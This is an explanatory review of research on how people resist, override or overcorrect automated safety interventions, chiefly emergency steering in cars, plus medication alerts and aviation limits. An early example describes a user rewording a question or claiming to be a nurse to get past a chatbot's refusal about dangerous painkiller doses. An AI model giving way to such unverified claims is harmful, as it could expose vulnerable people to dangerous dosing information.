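# How people override or overcorrect automated safety interventions, and whether overrides can be prevented

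## What overriding and overcorrecting an automated safety action mean

An automated safety intervention is an action that a system starts by itself to prevent harm. For example, a car steers away from an obstacle, an insulin pump suspends delivery when blood sugar drops, a chatbot refuses a request, or a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) stops before running a command that could destroy data. People often push against these actions, cancel them, react more strongly than the situation needs or switch the system off, and sometimes they are right to. Researchers have studied this behaviour for decades in vehicles, aircraft and hospitals, but much more recently with chatbots and coding agents.

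A driver on a country road has not seen a cyclist ahead on the right, so the car steers itself to the left. The driver feels the wheel move, grips it and pulls right. This pull is counteraction, which means force or input against an intervention while it is under way, whether or not it is intentional or successful. An override is a person's act that cancels, reverses or lifts an intervention. If pulling the wheel or pressing a button cancels the swerve, the driver has overridden the system. Overcorrection is a response that is larger or longer than the situation needs and creates a new risk, such as pulling so hard that the car runs off the right side of the road.

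Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a user what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The user can reword the question or claim to be a nurse. A rewording counts as counteraction if it fails and as an override if it gets the answer. A user who moves every later question to an unfiltered model because of one refusal has overcorrected.

An intervention's authority is how much it may do and how hard it is to override. This includes how far the car may turn and whether a nurse's word is enough to override the chatbot.

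Some design researchers use "intervention" to mean an action by the person rather than by the automation. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers walks past. That act is an override. Herrmann also requires that it lapse after a while and the automation resume, which distinguishes cancelling one manoeuvre from switching the system off permanently.

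### Why a high override rate can be good news

An intervention is justified if it responds to a real danger and is a false activation if it doesn't. The person can accept or override either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified intervention** | The car misses the cyclist | The car hits the cyclist, unless the driver avoids the collision some other way |
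| **False activation** | The car swerves around a shadow into the next lane | The car stays in its lane |

A raw override rate counts overrides of false interventions and overrides of justified ones together. Suppose half of all automatic swerves in each of two car models are false. Both models would have an override rate of 50% if drivers of one cancelled every false swerve and no justified ones, while drivers of the other cancelled every justified swerve and no false ones.

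Hospital data show the same problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae et al., 2022) examined 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Each alert was a line of text beside the order that the physician did not have to answer, so the alerts were closer to warnings than to interventions. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used patient records to judge each alert and each response. Physicians had overridden 355 of the alerts (92.9%). The reviewers judged 340 of those overrides correct because the alert did not fit the patient, and the other 15 wrong.

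About 96% of the overrides were right. But only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and physicians overrode 15 of them, more than half. In another 8 cases, the alert was irrelevant and the response was wrong. The reviewers could not reach a decision on 6 cases.

These proportions do not describe the hospital's alerts in general, because the sample came from 20 medication alerts that physicians override often. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant, and they agreed less on whether the response was right. The computer log recorded only 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden, but the records showed many more overrides, because physicians would drop an order after an alert and then enter the same one again within 48 hours.

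Overriding a justified alert can be appropriate. According to the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, studies accept reasons such as "will monitor as recommended" if the patient's chart supports them. In such cases the danger is real, but the physician deals with it another way, like a driver who cancels an automated swerve and brakes in time.

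People can also err by accepting what an automated system does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses two cases from missile defence to contrast automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, with relying on it too little. In 2003, in some of the friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot system, a human operator confirmed an engagement against a target that the system had misidentified. In 1988, the AEGIS system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Neither case is strictly an override, but together they make it hard to treat fewer overrides as a goal in itself, because more deference to the system might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown but would not have prevented the Patriot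 incidents.

### Four kinds of response

A driver may pull on the steering wheel after judging an automated swerve to be a mistake, or before judging it at all. The torque sensor's reading can be the same in both cases.

Reflexive counteraction occurs within about a second, before the person understands what is happening. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) confronted 40 people in a driving simulator with an unavoidable collision and an automatic steering movement. Most held the wheel firmly or steered against the movement, much like a reflex. Most were also unaware that the system had intervened, so it would be odd to describe their resistance as disagreement with it.

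A deliberate override takes more time, because the person has to notice the intervention, decide that it is wrong or unwelcome, and act to stop it. Designers usually have this response in mind when they provide a cancel button. A better explanation of the intervention might change this response, but it would come too late for a driver whose hands have already moved.

An excessive response can grow out of either. It is worth measuring separately from the harm it may do, since it does not always cause harm. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA studied drivers with anti-lock and conventional brakes in a simulator and found that drivers can steer excessively when they try to avoid a crash, but that this did not lead to a significant number of road departures. A large steering angle is therefore only a reason to check where the car went.

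In later avoidance, people stop relying on the system or switch it off after the event. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Disuse means using automation too little, and misuse means relying on it too much. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research had found operators prone to both. Avoidance is easy to miss in a log of overrides because a system that is off produces none. If annoyed drivers disable automatic steering, the override rate falls even though those drivers have lost its protection.

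### Startle, reactance and approval fatigue

Startle is a bodily and emotional reaction to something abrupt and intense that a person takes as a threat. Its reflex part typically comes within 100 milliseconds and includes bending the elbows and closing the fingers, according to *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). If the person is holding a wheel or a control column, those movements could by themselves counteract the automated action. Surprise follows an event that does not fit what the person expected, even if the event is not abrupt or intense.

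Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight simulated scenarios, including a lightning strike and a false stall warning, while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Greater startle was associated with slower sorting, but surprise had no significant link to it. The pilots rated their own startle, and sorting numbers is different from flying, so the result supports only the fairly modest claim that a person may have less attention to spare for working out whether the machine is right in the half-minute after being startled. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* covers literature on accidents such as Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose pilot responded to a stall by instinctively pulling back on the controls.

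Reactance is the urge to regain a freedom that one feels has been taken away. It can make people override an automated action they would otherwise accept. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces it through social psychology, clinical psychology and communication research. *Don't touch that dial* (Heatherly, Baker and Canfield, 2023) distinguishes people who override a smart thermostat because the room is cold from those who do so only to regain control. In the study, 500 people saw notices from an imaginary thermostat. Reactance was higher when the notice used commanding language, gave no reason, or announced a setting two degrees below the lowest temperature the person liked. When the setting was unwelcome, a line about the weather outside reduced reactance and raised acceptance. The study doesn't show how drivers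 or patients behave, because the thermostat was meant to save energy rather than prevent harm, and participants only said what they would do.

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes with answering many permission prompts, such as a coding agent's requests to run commands. The person still clicks "yes" but no longer reads the question. The best-documented similar problem is alert fatigue in hospitals, which Park and colleagues describe as the tendency of users who receive too many warnings to overlook most of them, including the relevant ones. The Seoul system issued 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders in under a year. Park and colleagues suggest habit as an explanation for the 15 wrong overrides but did not test it. Unlike the passive alerts in Seoul, a permission prompt stops the work until someone answers, which could make people more careful or just quicker to click.

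### How letting go can produce an overcorrection

A person can overcorrect without panic or misjudgement. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not data.

A system turns a steering wheel to the left with a torque (turning force) of 4 newton-metres while the driver pushes right with 6, so the net torque is 2 newton-metres to the right. Then the system detects the driver's resistance and lets go at once. The driver is still pushing with 6, so the net torque to the right triples from 2 to 6 newton-metres, although the driver has done nothing new. Until the driver eases off, the wheel turns right much faster than before, and the car may veer toward whatever the system was steering it away from.

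In a real car, friction, the wheel's inertia and the tyres' tendency to straighten also affect the size of the jump. By the same logic, a stronger system may make matters worse. If it pushes with 8 and the driver needs 10 to get the same net 2, the net push increases fivefold when the system stops pushing. Fading out the system's torque would give the driver time to relax.

The example assumes a coupled system, in which the person's input still acts on the machine during the intervention. In a decoupled system, the machine ignores that input, so the person and the system no longer work against each other, but the problem at the end of the intervention remains. *adas collision avoidance*, from Bundeswehr University Munich, points out that if the intervention bypasses the steering wheel, the steering wheel's position no longer matches that of the road wheels when the driver takes over again,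 especially if the driver has turned it in the meantime.

### The dimensions of authority

Designers can raise or lower authority along five dimensions, and a change in one need not touch the others.

- Strength is how forcefully the system acts: the torque on a wheel, or the difference between a chatbot that adds a caution and one that declines to answer.
- Duration is how long the action lasts. A swerve may take a second or two, while a refusal may cover one message or close the conversation.
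- Repeats are the number of times the system may act again, above all after the person has already cancelled it once.
- Scope is the range of situations and controls that the intervention may touch. A chatbot may refuse questions about lethal doses or all questions about medicines.
- Ease of override runs from a light touch on the wheel to a hard stop, a block that the user cannot dismiss alone.

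Aircraft makers have taken opposite positions on whether pilots should be able to override automated limits. According to Kahn and colleagues, Airbus sets "hard" limits on the pilot's control, which prevent manoeuvres that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn the pilot but allow a pilot who insists to exceed them. Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to the crews.

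In a car, the choice is difficult because of false activations. Controllability means that an ordinary person can keep a false activation from causing harm, but anything that stops a driver from interfering with a necessary swerve is also liable to stop them from correcting a mistaken one. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues encountered this conflict in two simulator studies and one test-track study, reported in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. Delaying the driver's ability to override might help. The Munich researchers' list of design questions includes whether drivers should be able to override at any time or only after a "shock period", so that their first reflex has no effect. This would help when the danger is real, but in a false activation the driver would have to wait out the shock period while the car went the wrong way.

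### Fixed rules and learned AI

Much of the best evidence comes from machines that contain little or no learned AI. Rule-based automation acts on conditions that engineers wrote down, while learned AI acts on patterns derived from training data. Most of the experiments with steering, braking and lane correction used fixed rules or manoeuvres that the experimenters had scripted. Stall protection in aircraft, medication alerts and the usual insulin-pump controls are also rule-based. Chatbots, coding agents and some safety filters (programs that change a person's command only when it would lead to an unsafe state) use learned AI. A single product can use both. A car may use a trained network to recognise a cyclist and a fixed rule to decide when to steer, and a learned coding agent may stop because a command is on a list of forbidden ones.

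Whether a threshold or a neural network triggers an intervention often matters little for questions about people. A driver who feels the wheel jerk cannot tell which one caused it, and the startle reflex depends on how abrupt the jerk is. The experiments are therefore direct evidence about hand movements, reflexes and attention.

They are only indirect evidence about AI systems. A fixed rule makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so people can learn when to discount it. A learned system's errors can be harder to predict, and they can change when its developer retrains it. The share of false activations will also differ, and that share largely determines whether an override is sensible. Park and colleagues attribute the many needless alerts in Seoul to rules that ignored differences between patients, and they suggest that machine learning could make alerts more accurate.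 If it did, ignoring nine alerts in ten would become dangerous, although it was mostly sound practice with the alerts they examined.

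## What drivers do when the car swerves by itself

A driver can resist an automatic swerve by keeping a tight grip. Suppose the system turns the steering wheel 30 degrees left (the numbers are invented). A driver who only holds on may stop the wheel at 15 degrees, so the car still moves left, but less than it needs to. A driver who counter-steers turns the wheel back to the right, perhaps all the way to the center, and undoes the swerve. A driver who turns it to 40 degrees right of center and heads for a ditch has overcorrected. Experiments have measured holding on and counter-steering much better than overcorrection.

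### A swerve that few drivers noticed

In a simulator experiment, Fricke and colleagues tested a collision mitigation system that steers the car to make a crash less severe. On the first of three drives, when drivers did not know that the car might steer for them, most resisted the automatic steering and few noticed it. About half of the drivers braked.

Some drivers probably braked and resisted the wheel at the same time, which could reduce the swerve more than either reaction alone. Tyres have limited grip for both slowing and turning, so hard braking during a swerve can leave the car less able to turn, and holding the wheel firmly then reduces the turn further.

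The majority who reacted strongly includes both drivers who held on and drivers who counter-steered, so we can't tell from it how many actively pushed the other way. The difference matters for safety because an active push can take the car past its original course. A stiff arm works roughly like a spring, pulling the wheel back towards where it was, but it doesn't by itself make the car overshoot.

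The swerve was justified, and Fricke and colleagues conclude that resisting it makes the system less effective. Resisting could make the collision worse, but the collision would have happened anyway.

Before the second drive, the researchers told the participants to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly fewer of them then held it tightly. That is encouraging because it means drivers can change their grip. However, the drivers had already been through one collision, so experience may have helped as well as the instruction. They had also just heard the instruction from a researcher, and it may have less effect on drivers who read it in a car manual two years earlier.

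Fricke and colleagues suggest informing drivers shortly before the system steers. The second drive supports this only indirectly, because drivers instructed before the journey have plenty of time to comply, while drivers informed in an emergency have to notice the message, understand it and relax their hands before the wheel moves.

The third drive included a false activation. By then the participants had experienced two collisions and practised a loose grip, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an unprepared driver reacts when the car swerves for no reason.

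### A car that was already driving itself

Drivers in a real car on a test track hardly resisted when it swerved. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) studied conditional automation (Level 3), in which the system does all the driving and the person may look away but must take over on request. Such cars were hard to obtain for research, so an experimenter in the back seat drove with a second set of controls. The researchers told participants that this person could take over if necessary.

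The 36 participants first spent about two hours on public roads, changing 20 times between manual driving and two levels of automation. They knew that at the higher level they did not have to watch the road, hold the wheel or keep a foot near the pedals. On the test track, their car was following another at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) when a cardboard box appeared in the lane. Participants did not need to do anything, because their car swerved around the box if the car in front braked, and braked if the car in front swerved.

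Thirty-four people had usable video, 18 from the swerve group and 16 from the braking group. One person in each group switched off the automation, both by pressing the brake pedal. In the swerve group, five people reached for the steering wheel and four for the brake. Nobody in either group reached for the cancel button, possibly because the training had emphasised the brake.

The only driver who overrode a swerve moved quickly but took longer to decide to intervene. The driver's foot moved towards the brake after 0.2 seconds and the hands towards the wheel after 0.46 seconds, but the driver did not press the brake until 2.31 seconds after the manoeuvre began. The driver steered only after the car had finished changing lanes, and the car followed much the same path as those in which nobody intervened. The person who overrode the braking steered around the box and stopped in the next lane,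 perhaps copying the car in front.

Two overrides are too few to support Britten and colleagues' conclusion that drivers do not overcorrect after a sudden manoeuvre of this kind. The researchers themselves caution that these two people may not be typical. The low rate of overrides is also uncertain. One person in 18 is about 6%, but with so small a group the 95% confidence interval extends to about 27%.

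The count also includes only participants who cancelled the automation with the brake or the button, so a push on the steering wheel alone would not have counted. Only seven of the 18 people in the swerve group had a hand on the wheel or a foot on the brake beforehand, or reached for either during the manoeuvre. The other 11 could not have resisted at the wheel because they were not holding it.

Safe-D, the research consortium that funded the work, has a project page titled *Human Factors of Driving Automation*. The page describes the same 36 participants and lists the paper by Britten and colleagues as its publication, so the two are one study, although a search may list them separately.

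### Drivers who do step in

Drivers intervened far more often in Japanese simulator experiments with Level 3 cars. *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023) found that many drivers intervened when the automated car steered to escape an imminent collision. Drivers who intervened while the lateral control force was particularly high tended to increase the risk, plausibly because the car is then changing direction fastest and an input that would be harmless a second later can disturb it badly.

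In the first report of the same name, Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka found that when the car suspended its emergency manoeuvre because the driver had stepped in, the risk of collision fell if there was no vehicle alongside and rose if there was one. They suggest that the system should sometimes inhibit the driver's input, for instance when the driver steers towards a car in the next lane.

*Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre* (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports how often drivers steered in such an emergency. Forty-two employees of a car research institute were travelling at 100 km/h in a simulated automated car when the vehicle in front stopped abruptly. Their car braked as hard as it could but was still going to hit the obstacle at 23 km/h. Eighteen of the 42 tried to steer.

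For 21 participants, another car was travelling just behind them in the next lane, and 8 of them steered. For the other 21, the lane was empty, and 10 steered. Steering had no effect in the simulation, because the researchers wanted to know how people would feel about being unable to steer. If it had worked, steering into the empty lane could have avoided the crash, while steering into the occupied lane would have caused another one.

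Nearly the same share of people steered whether or not steering would have saved them. They may not have checked the next lane, and they had hardly any time to do so, with little more than a second and a half to the obstacle. But the groups were small, so a real difference in caution could easily have gone unnoticed. The figures also concern steering during automatic braking, not resistance to an automatic swerve. The participants had just completed an experiment on emergency steering, so they were not completely unprepared for what happened in the simulator.

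### Overcorrection, startle and confusion

Designers have long worried that drivers may react dangerously when a car moves on its own. An "active" warning takes partial control of the car, for instance by steering a drifting car back towards its lane. A conference paper from a US government project, *Crash Warning Interface Metrics* (Robinson, Lerner and colleagues), lists examples of inappropriate reactions to such warnings, including overcorrection in steering, strong sideways acceleration, severe braking, startle and confusion.

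Robinson and colleagues tested 90 people in a simulator, in five groups of 18. One group had no warning system. Two had a passive warning, either a sound or a vibrating steering wheel, and the other two felt a weak or a strong steering torque against the drift. The researchers had drivers reach into the back seat and trace a simulated insect on a touch screen so that they would miss the drift. Meanwhile, the simulator nudged the car out of its lane without any motion the driver could feel.

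The drivers without a warning system showed the most inappropriate behaviours, and both torque groups showed significantly fewer. Without an intervention, a driver can overcorrect after looking up to find the car already across the line, with more to correct and less time to do it. A count of harsh reactions to an intervention therefore means little without a count from similar drivers who had no intervention.

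The total combines several kinds of behaviour, so it does not show whether overcorrection or startle individually became rarer. The drivers' ratings give a rough indication of confusion. People who had felt a steering torque found their warning harder to interpret than people who had heard a sound or felt a vibration. They also found it less helpful, even though the torque appeared to do more to keep cars in their lanes. However, each driver rated only the warning they had experienced, and those who later rated a warning hard to interpret may not have been confused at the wheel.

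A false activation in a construction zone comes closer to a test of overcorrection, because the system acted when no car was leaving its lane. The strong-torque group steered earlier than the other groups, with higher peak steering rates, stronger acceleration and more abrupt changes in acceleration. Robinson and colleagues attribute these larger, unnecessary movements to the drivers, but the system itself may have caused some of the difference. They warn in the same paper that drivers' responses are harder to measure from vehicle movements when the car does some of the steering or braking. A large steering movement is also not necessarily an overcorrection.

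The clearest reports of danger come from two simulator studies, reviewed by Britten and colleagues, that required drivers to take control in the middle of a critical automated manoeuvre. Drivers who took over during a lane change tended to leave their lane unsafely or hit an obstacle, and those who took over during braking tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. These overcorrections suggest what an override can lead to. The studies don't show how often drivers would override by choice, and people who have to take over may act more forcefully than people who decide to.

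### Why the results differ

The experiments on emergency manoeuvres differed in several respects at once.

| | Who was driving before | Hands | Emergency | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fricke and colleagues, first drive | The participant | On the wheel | Unavoidable collision, automatic steering | Most held firm or counter-steered, and about half braked |
| Britten and colleagues, swerve group | The automation, as far as the participant was concerned | Mostly off | Moderate swerve around a box | 1 of 18 cancelled it |
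| Homma and colleagues, second report | The automation | Off, as instructed | Imminent collision, automatic steering | Many intervened |
| Kuriyama and colleagues | The automation | Off, as instructed | Very hard automatic braking | 18 of 42 steered |

Hand position can explain only part of the contrast between the first two rows. Someone who is already steering has tense arms and a course in mind, and a sudden torque disturbs both. Someone with their hands in their lap first has to reach for the wheel, and by then part of the swerve is over. But many participants in the Japanese study intervened even though the researchers had told them to take their hands and feet off the controls and relax.

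Some of that may be because the researchers briefed participants differently about emergencies. The Japanese participants heard in advance that the system might have to make an emergency manoeuvre, that it might not succeed and that they could step in if they expected a crash. Britten and colleagues' participants had no such warning and spent two uneventful hours with the automation. Britten and colleagues interpret the lack of intervention as trust, though they did not measure trust with a questionnaire. The participants may also have trusted the person in the back seat.

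The manoeuvres also differed in how alarming they were. The swerve on the test track reached about 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity, and the researchers deliberately kept it well below the car's limits. In the experiment by Kuriyama and colleagues, the car braked about three times as hard. The time available on the test track is less clear, because Britten and colleagues planned for the swerve to begin about 78 metres from the box, almost four seconds away at that speed, but also give an average gap of 1.5 seconds. On either figure, the drivers had more time than those in Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring's simulator study of critical braking, where the gap was about a third of a second or less and between 15.7% and 25.5% of drivers intervened.

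Severity alone does not predict who will step in. Britten and colleagues also cite a simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler, in which more than half of the drivers intervened while an automated car was carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to a safe state and hand control back, or to stop if nobody takes it. Stepping in is then closer to accepting control than to resisting the car, which is another reason to consider what drivers believed the car was about to do when comparing override rates.

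None of these experiments varied one condition while holding the others constant, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. Only Fricke and colleagues compared the same drivers before and after an instruction, but those drivers had also gained experience by then. Drivers are probably most likely to resist in the ordinary case, when they are steering with both hands on the wheel and have never felt it turn by itself. In a car that drives itself, the driver isn't gripping the wheel, but one who decides to intervene may do so halfway through the swerve, when a sudden input can do the most harm.

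## Making emergency steering stronger, weaker or impossible to resist

A car too close to an obstacle to stop can sometimes still steer around it, but drivers seldom try. Schneider's 2017 dissertation on how steering-wheel feedback affects drivers, *Einfluss der haptischen Rückmeldung am Lenkrad auf das Fahrerverhalten*, cites several studies in which most drivers braked when swerving might have been better. Automatic emergency steering could swerve for them, but many drivers hold the wheel still or push against it, as most did in Fricke and colleagues' simulator. Engineers can make the system stronger than the driver or briefly disconnect the driver from the steering, but either change also makes a false activation harder to correct.

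In most cars, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. With torque overlay, a motor adds torque to the driver's, and the combined torque steers the car. A car with steer-by-wire doesn't need the shaft. A sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel, and a computer sends a command to a motor that turns the road wheels. If the computer temporarily ignores the sensor, the driver is decoupled.

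A system that holds the wheel at a chosen angle acts much like a spring, pulling harder the further the driver turns the wheel away from that angle. Automation impedance is roughly the stiffness of this spring. The higher the impedance, the more force the driver needs to change an automated swerve.

In the main experiments on these designs, the researchers decided in advance when the system would act, so the results do not depend on how well an AI recognises obstacles.

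### Pushing harder than the driver

Earlier tests in interactIVe, a European research project, had shown that applying a gentle torque to the steering wheel has almost no effect because drivers counteract it. Hesse and colleagues therefore used a stronger torque in the first of three studies at the German Aerospace Center. It reached as much as 9.9 newton-metres, about what a five-kilogram weight hanging from the side of a steering wheel would produce.

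Forty people drove at 100 km/h along a simulated country road. A vehicle suddenly appeared in their lane 2.1 seconds ahead, too close for them to stop. For 30 of them, an emergency steering system began steering into the left lane 0.7 seconds later. Ten of these drivers had no warning, ten first felt two short tugs of the wheel to the left, and ten heard a beep. The other ten drove without the system.

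Every driver without the system crashed. With it, three drivers out of ten avoided the crash when there was no warning, five when they felt the tugs and four when they heard the beep. The car had to move 1.85 metres sideways to clear the obstacle, but the group averages were only 1.52 to 1.83 metres. Even at this torque, some drivers held the wheel or steered back hard enough to defeat the swerve.

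On a second drive, the system steered the same 30 drivers to the left for no reason, with traffic approaching in the other lane. Hesse and colleagues counted a false activation as controlled if the car moved no more than 0.85 metres sideways, because it left its lane if it moved further. In groups of ten, three drivers managed this without a warning, six with the tugs and one with the beep. The tugs pointed in the direction of the coming swerve, which may have helped drivers brace against it. With such small groups, only the difference between the tugs and the beep was statistically significant.

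The same torque was too weak in 18 of 30 emergencies and too strong in 20 of 30 false activations. Reducing it would presumably have made the system fail in more emergencies, while increasing it would the false activations harder to resist. Hesse and colleagues conclude that adjusting the torque alone cannot make such a system both effective and controllable, at least in the situations they tested. Their drivers had already felt the car swerve once before the false activation, an advantage most motorists would lack.

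### Ignoring the driver for half a second

Drivers' resistance might be easier to deal with if most of it is brief. In Schneider's account, drivers automatically correct for an unexpected torque as a disturbance, much as they would for a rut in the road. People process what they feel faster than what they see, so drivers keep correcting until they have looked at the situation and formed a new aim. Schneider's seven experiments support a role for these fast corrections.

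The timing also fits an earlier simulator study, *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios* (Purucker, Neukum and Schneider, 2015). People drove through city traffic in which obstacles suddenly appeared from the side of the road, and they damped the automatic steering between about 200 and 600 milliseconds.

A system could ignore the driver during these first moments. Hesse and colleagues' second study tested this on a track in a Volkswagen Passat with steer-by-wire. The 45 participants thought they were there to try out the steering. As they drove at 50 km/h, an obstacle appeared that covered half the lane, again too late to avoid by braking alone. Fifteen drivers had no assistance. Another 15 felt a torque towards the free side, but their steering wheel still controlled the car throughout. For the last 15, the car ignored the steering wheel for half a second. They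 could regain control over the next 0.3 seconds by counter-steering, and after that it returned to them automatically.

All 15 coupled drivers hit the obstacle, as did all 15 drivers without assistance, but 14 of the 15 decoupled drivers missed it. During the false activation, all 15 coupled drivers kept the car in its lane and none of the decoupled drivers did, even though the researchers had lowered the speed to 30 km/h for safety.

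The coupled system hardly steered, so the contrast is not simply between coupling and decoupling. In the emergency, the cars of coupled drivers moved an average of 0.45 metres sideways, compared with 0.36 metres for drivers with no assistance. In the false activation they moved 0.17 metres. A swerve this small is easy to control, but it is also close to having no system. The decoupled drivers had little opportunity to show any skill, because nothing they did in the first half-second had any effect. Their cars strayed an average of 1.82 metres.

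### Returning control when the driver counter-steers

A timer works the same way whatever the driver does. In the test-track data, Hesse and colleagues saw that drivers had counter-steered by less than 22 degrees when the swerve was justified and by more than that when it was false. In their third study, the system therefore ignored counter-steering until it passed 22 degrees, so that a firm grip or a flinch would have no effect but a determined pull would count as an override.

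Fifty-seven people took part in this study, in the simulator and again at 100 km/h. All 15 drivers without the system crashed. Of the 42 with it, 37 avoided the crash, with no significant difference between those who had felt a warning tug, a vibration or nothing beforehand. In the false activation, all 42 drivers overrode the swerve, but all had left their lane. They passed the threshold after about 0.7 seconds on average, and the cars strayed between 1.69 and 1.97 metres, depending on the group.

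| Design | Crashes avoided | False activations controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled, up to 9.9 newton-metres (simulator) | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Coupled throughout (test track) | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Decoupled for half a second (test track) | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Decoupled until 22 degrees of counter-steering (simulator) | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

A rough calculation shows why 0.7 seconds is too long. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* for a time *t* before the driver's correction takes effect, it moves ½*at*² and reaches a sideways speed of *at*. If the driver then steers back equally hard, the car takes the same time again to stop moving sideways and covers another ½*at*², for a total of *at*². According to Hesse and colleagues, even a reaction after 0.5 seconds takes the car more than 0.85 metres sideways at this speed. Because the distance grows with the square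 of the delay, a reaction after 0.7 seconds roughly doubles it to 1.7 metres, which is close to what the researchers measured. To stay in their lane, drivers would have had to recognise the mistake and turn the wheel past 22 degrees in less than half a second. By Purucker and colleagues' timing, many would still have been reacting by reflex.

The drivers seemed to distinguish the real emergency from the false activation. In the real emergency their cars moved about three metres sideways, so most drivers must have let the swerve finish. In the false activation they were right to resist and cut the swerve short, but they did so too late.

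A different threshold might work somewhat better. On the test track, the justified swerves were at 50 km/h and the false ones at 30 km/h. A slower car needs more steering for the same sideways movement, so the larger counter-steering in the false activations may partly reflect the lower speed. At 100 km/h, turning the wheel 22 degrees is a much sharper correction, and some drivers may have hesitated to make it. But a lower threshold would also let more reflexive steering override the system, and it would not shorten the time drivers need to notice the error.

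A car that leaves its lane may still avoid a collision, because an oncoming driver can react too. In *Automatic evasion seen from the opposing traffic* (Rüger, Nitsch and Färber, 2015), 48 people drove a real car on a test field at 50 km/h while a headset showed them a virtual road, on which an oncoming car swerved 0.75 or 1.25 metres into their lane. Each driver faced three such situations. Half of the drivers had two seconds until the other car reached the furthest point of its swerve, and none of them crashed in 72 encounters. The other half had one second and crashed in 22 of 72 encounters. Seventeen of those crashes happened when the other car was avoiding a child who had run into the road.

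Rüger and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore restrict automatic steering to cases where the oncoming traffic is far enough away or the swerve is small enough. The driver would then not have to override the system in half a second, but the restriction would also prevent the system from swerving in some real emergencies.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that no design had yet combined a large benefit with control over false activations, and they doubt that drivers can control a false emergency swerve. If drivers can't, the system itself would have to be extremely reliable. They also had not settled whether braking should count as an override or whether the system should ignore the brake pedal too, so that braking doesn't disturb the swerve.

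Two journal articles appear to describe these same experiments, so they should not count as further evidence. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 45 drivers on a test track and the same three conditions as the second study. *Evaluation of three different interaction designs for an automatic steering intervention* (Schieben, Griesche and colleagues, 2014) has several of the same researchers as the first study and seems to report the same experiment.

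### Weak, strong and decoupled steering compared

The German studies changed several things at once between designs. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) offers a cleaner comparison, in which three groups of 16 drivers had the same simulated car and the same obstacles. The car travelled at a constant 60 km/h, and the drivers could steer but not brake. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about one second ahead. The system then steered around it to the left.

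The system pulled the steering wheel towards its chosen angle with 5.96 newton-metres per radian of difference in the weak coupled group and 18.46 in the strong coupled group. A driver who held the wheel 30 degrees short of that angle would feel a pull of about 3 newton-metres from the weak system and nearly 10 from the strong one. Drivers in the decoupled group felt about the same pull as the weak group, but their steering had no effect on the car during the manoeuvre.

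Each driver encountered eight obstacles that the system handled as intended, for a total of 128 per group. On the last drive, the system failed without warning. For half the drivers in each group, it swerved into oncoming traffic although there was no obstacle. For the other half, an obstacle appeared and the system did nothing.

| Collisions | Weak coupled | Strong coupled | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
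| Justified interventions | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| False activations | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Failures to act | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The figures for decoupled steering in the first two rows reflect only the automation, because decoupled drivers could not change the car's path. The figures for weak and strong steering also reflect what drivers did. A stiffer wheel made it harder for them to spoil a justified swerve, but also harder to correct a false one. Drivers in the strong group reported that they had recognised the false activation but found it hard to override in time. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that startle slowed them down and that the stiff wheel then required more force than they could apply quickly. The researchers had also told these drivers that the system would always help, and the drivers had just experienced a series of correct swerves.

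All the automatic steering interventions that Purucker and colleagues tested reduced collisions, but neither a higher torque nor a steeper rise in torque made a significant difference to how well they worked. These results seem to differ from Bhardwaj and colleagues', most likely because Purucker and colleagues studied a push of a set size and duration, whereas the system in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator kept steering until the car was back in its lane and pulled harder as the driver resisted. Purucker and colleagues' study was also small, so it may have missed a real effect. Still, its results suggest that a push that gets the car moving sideways need not be as strong as possible.

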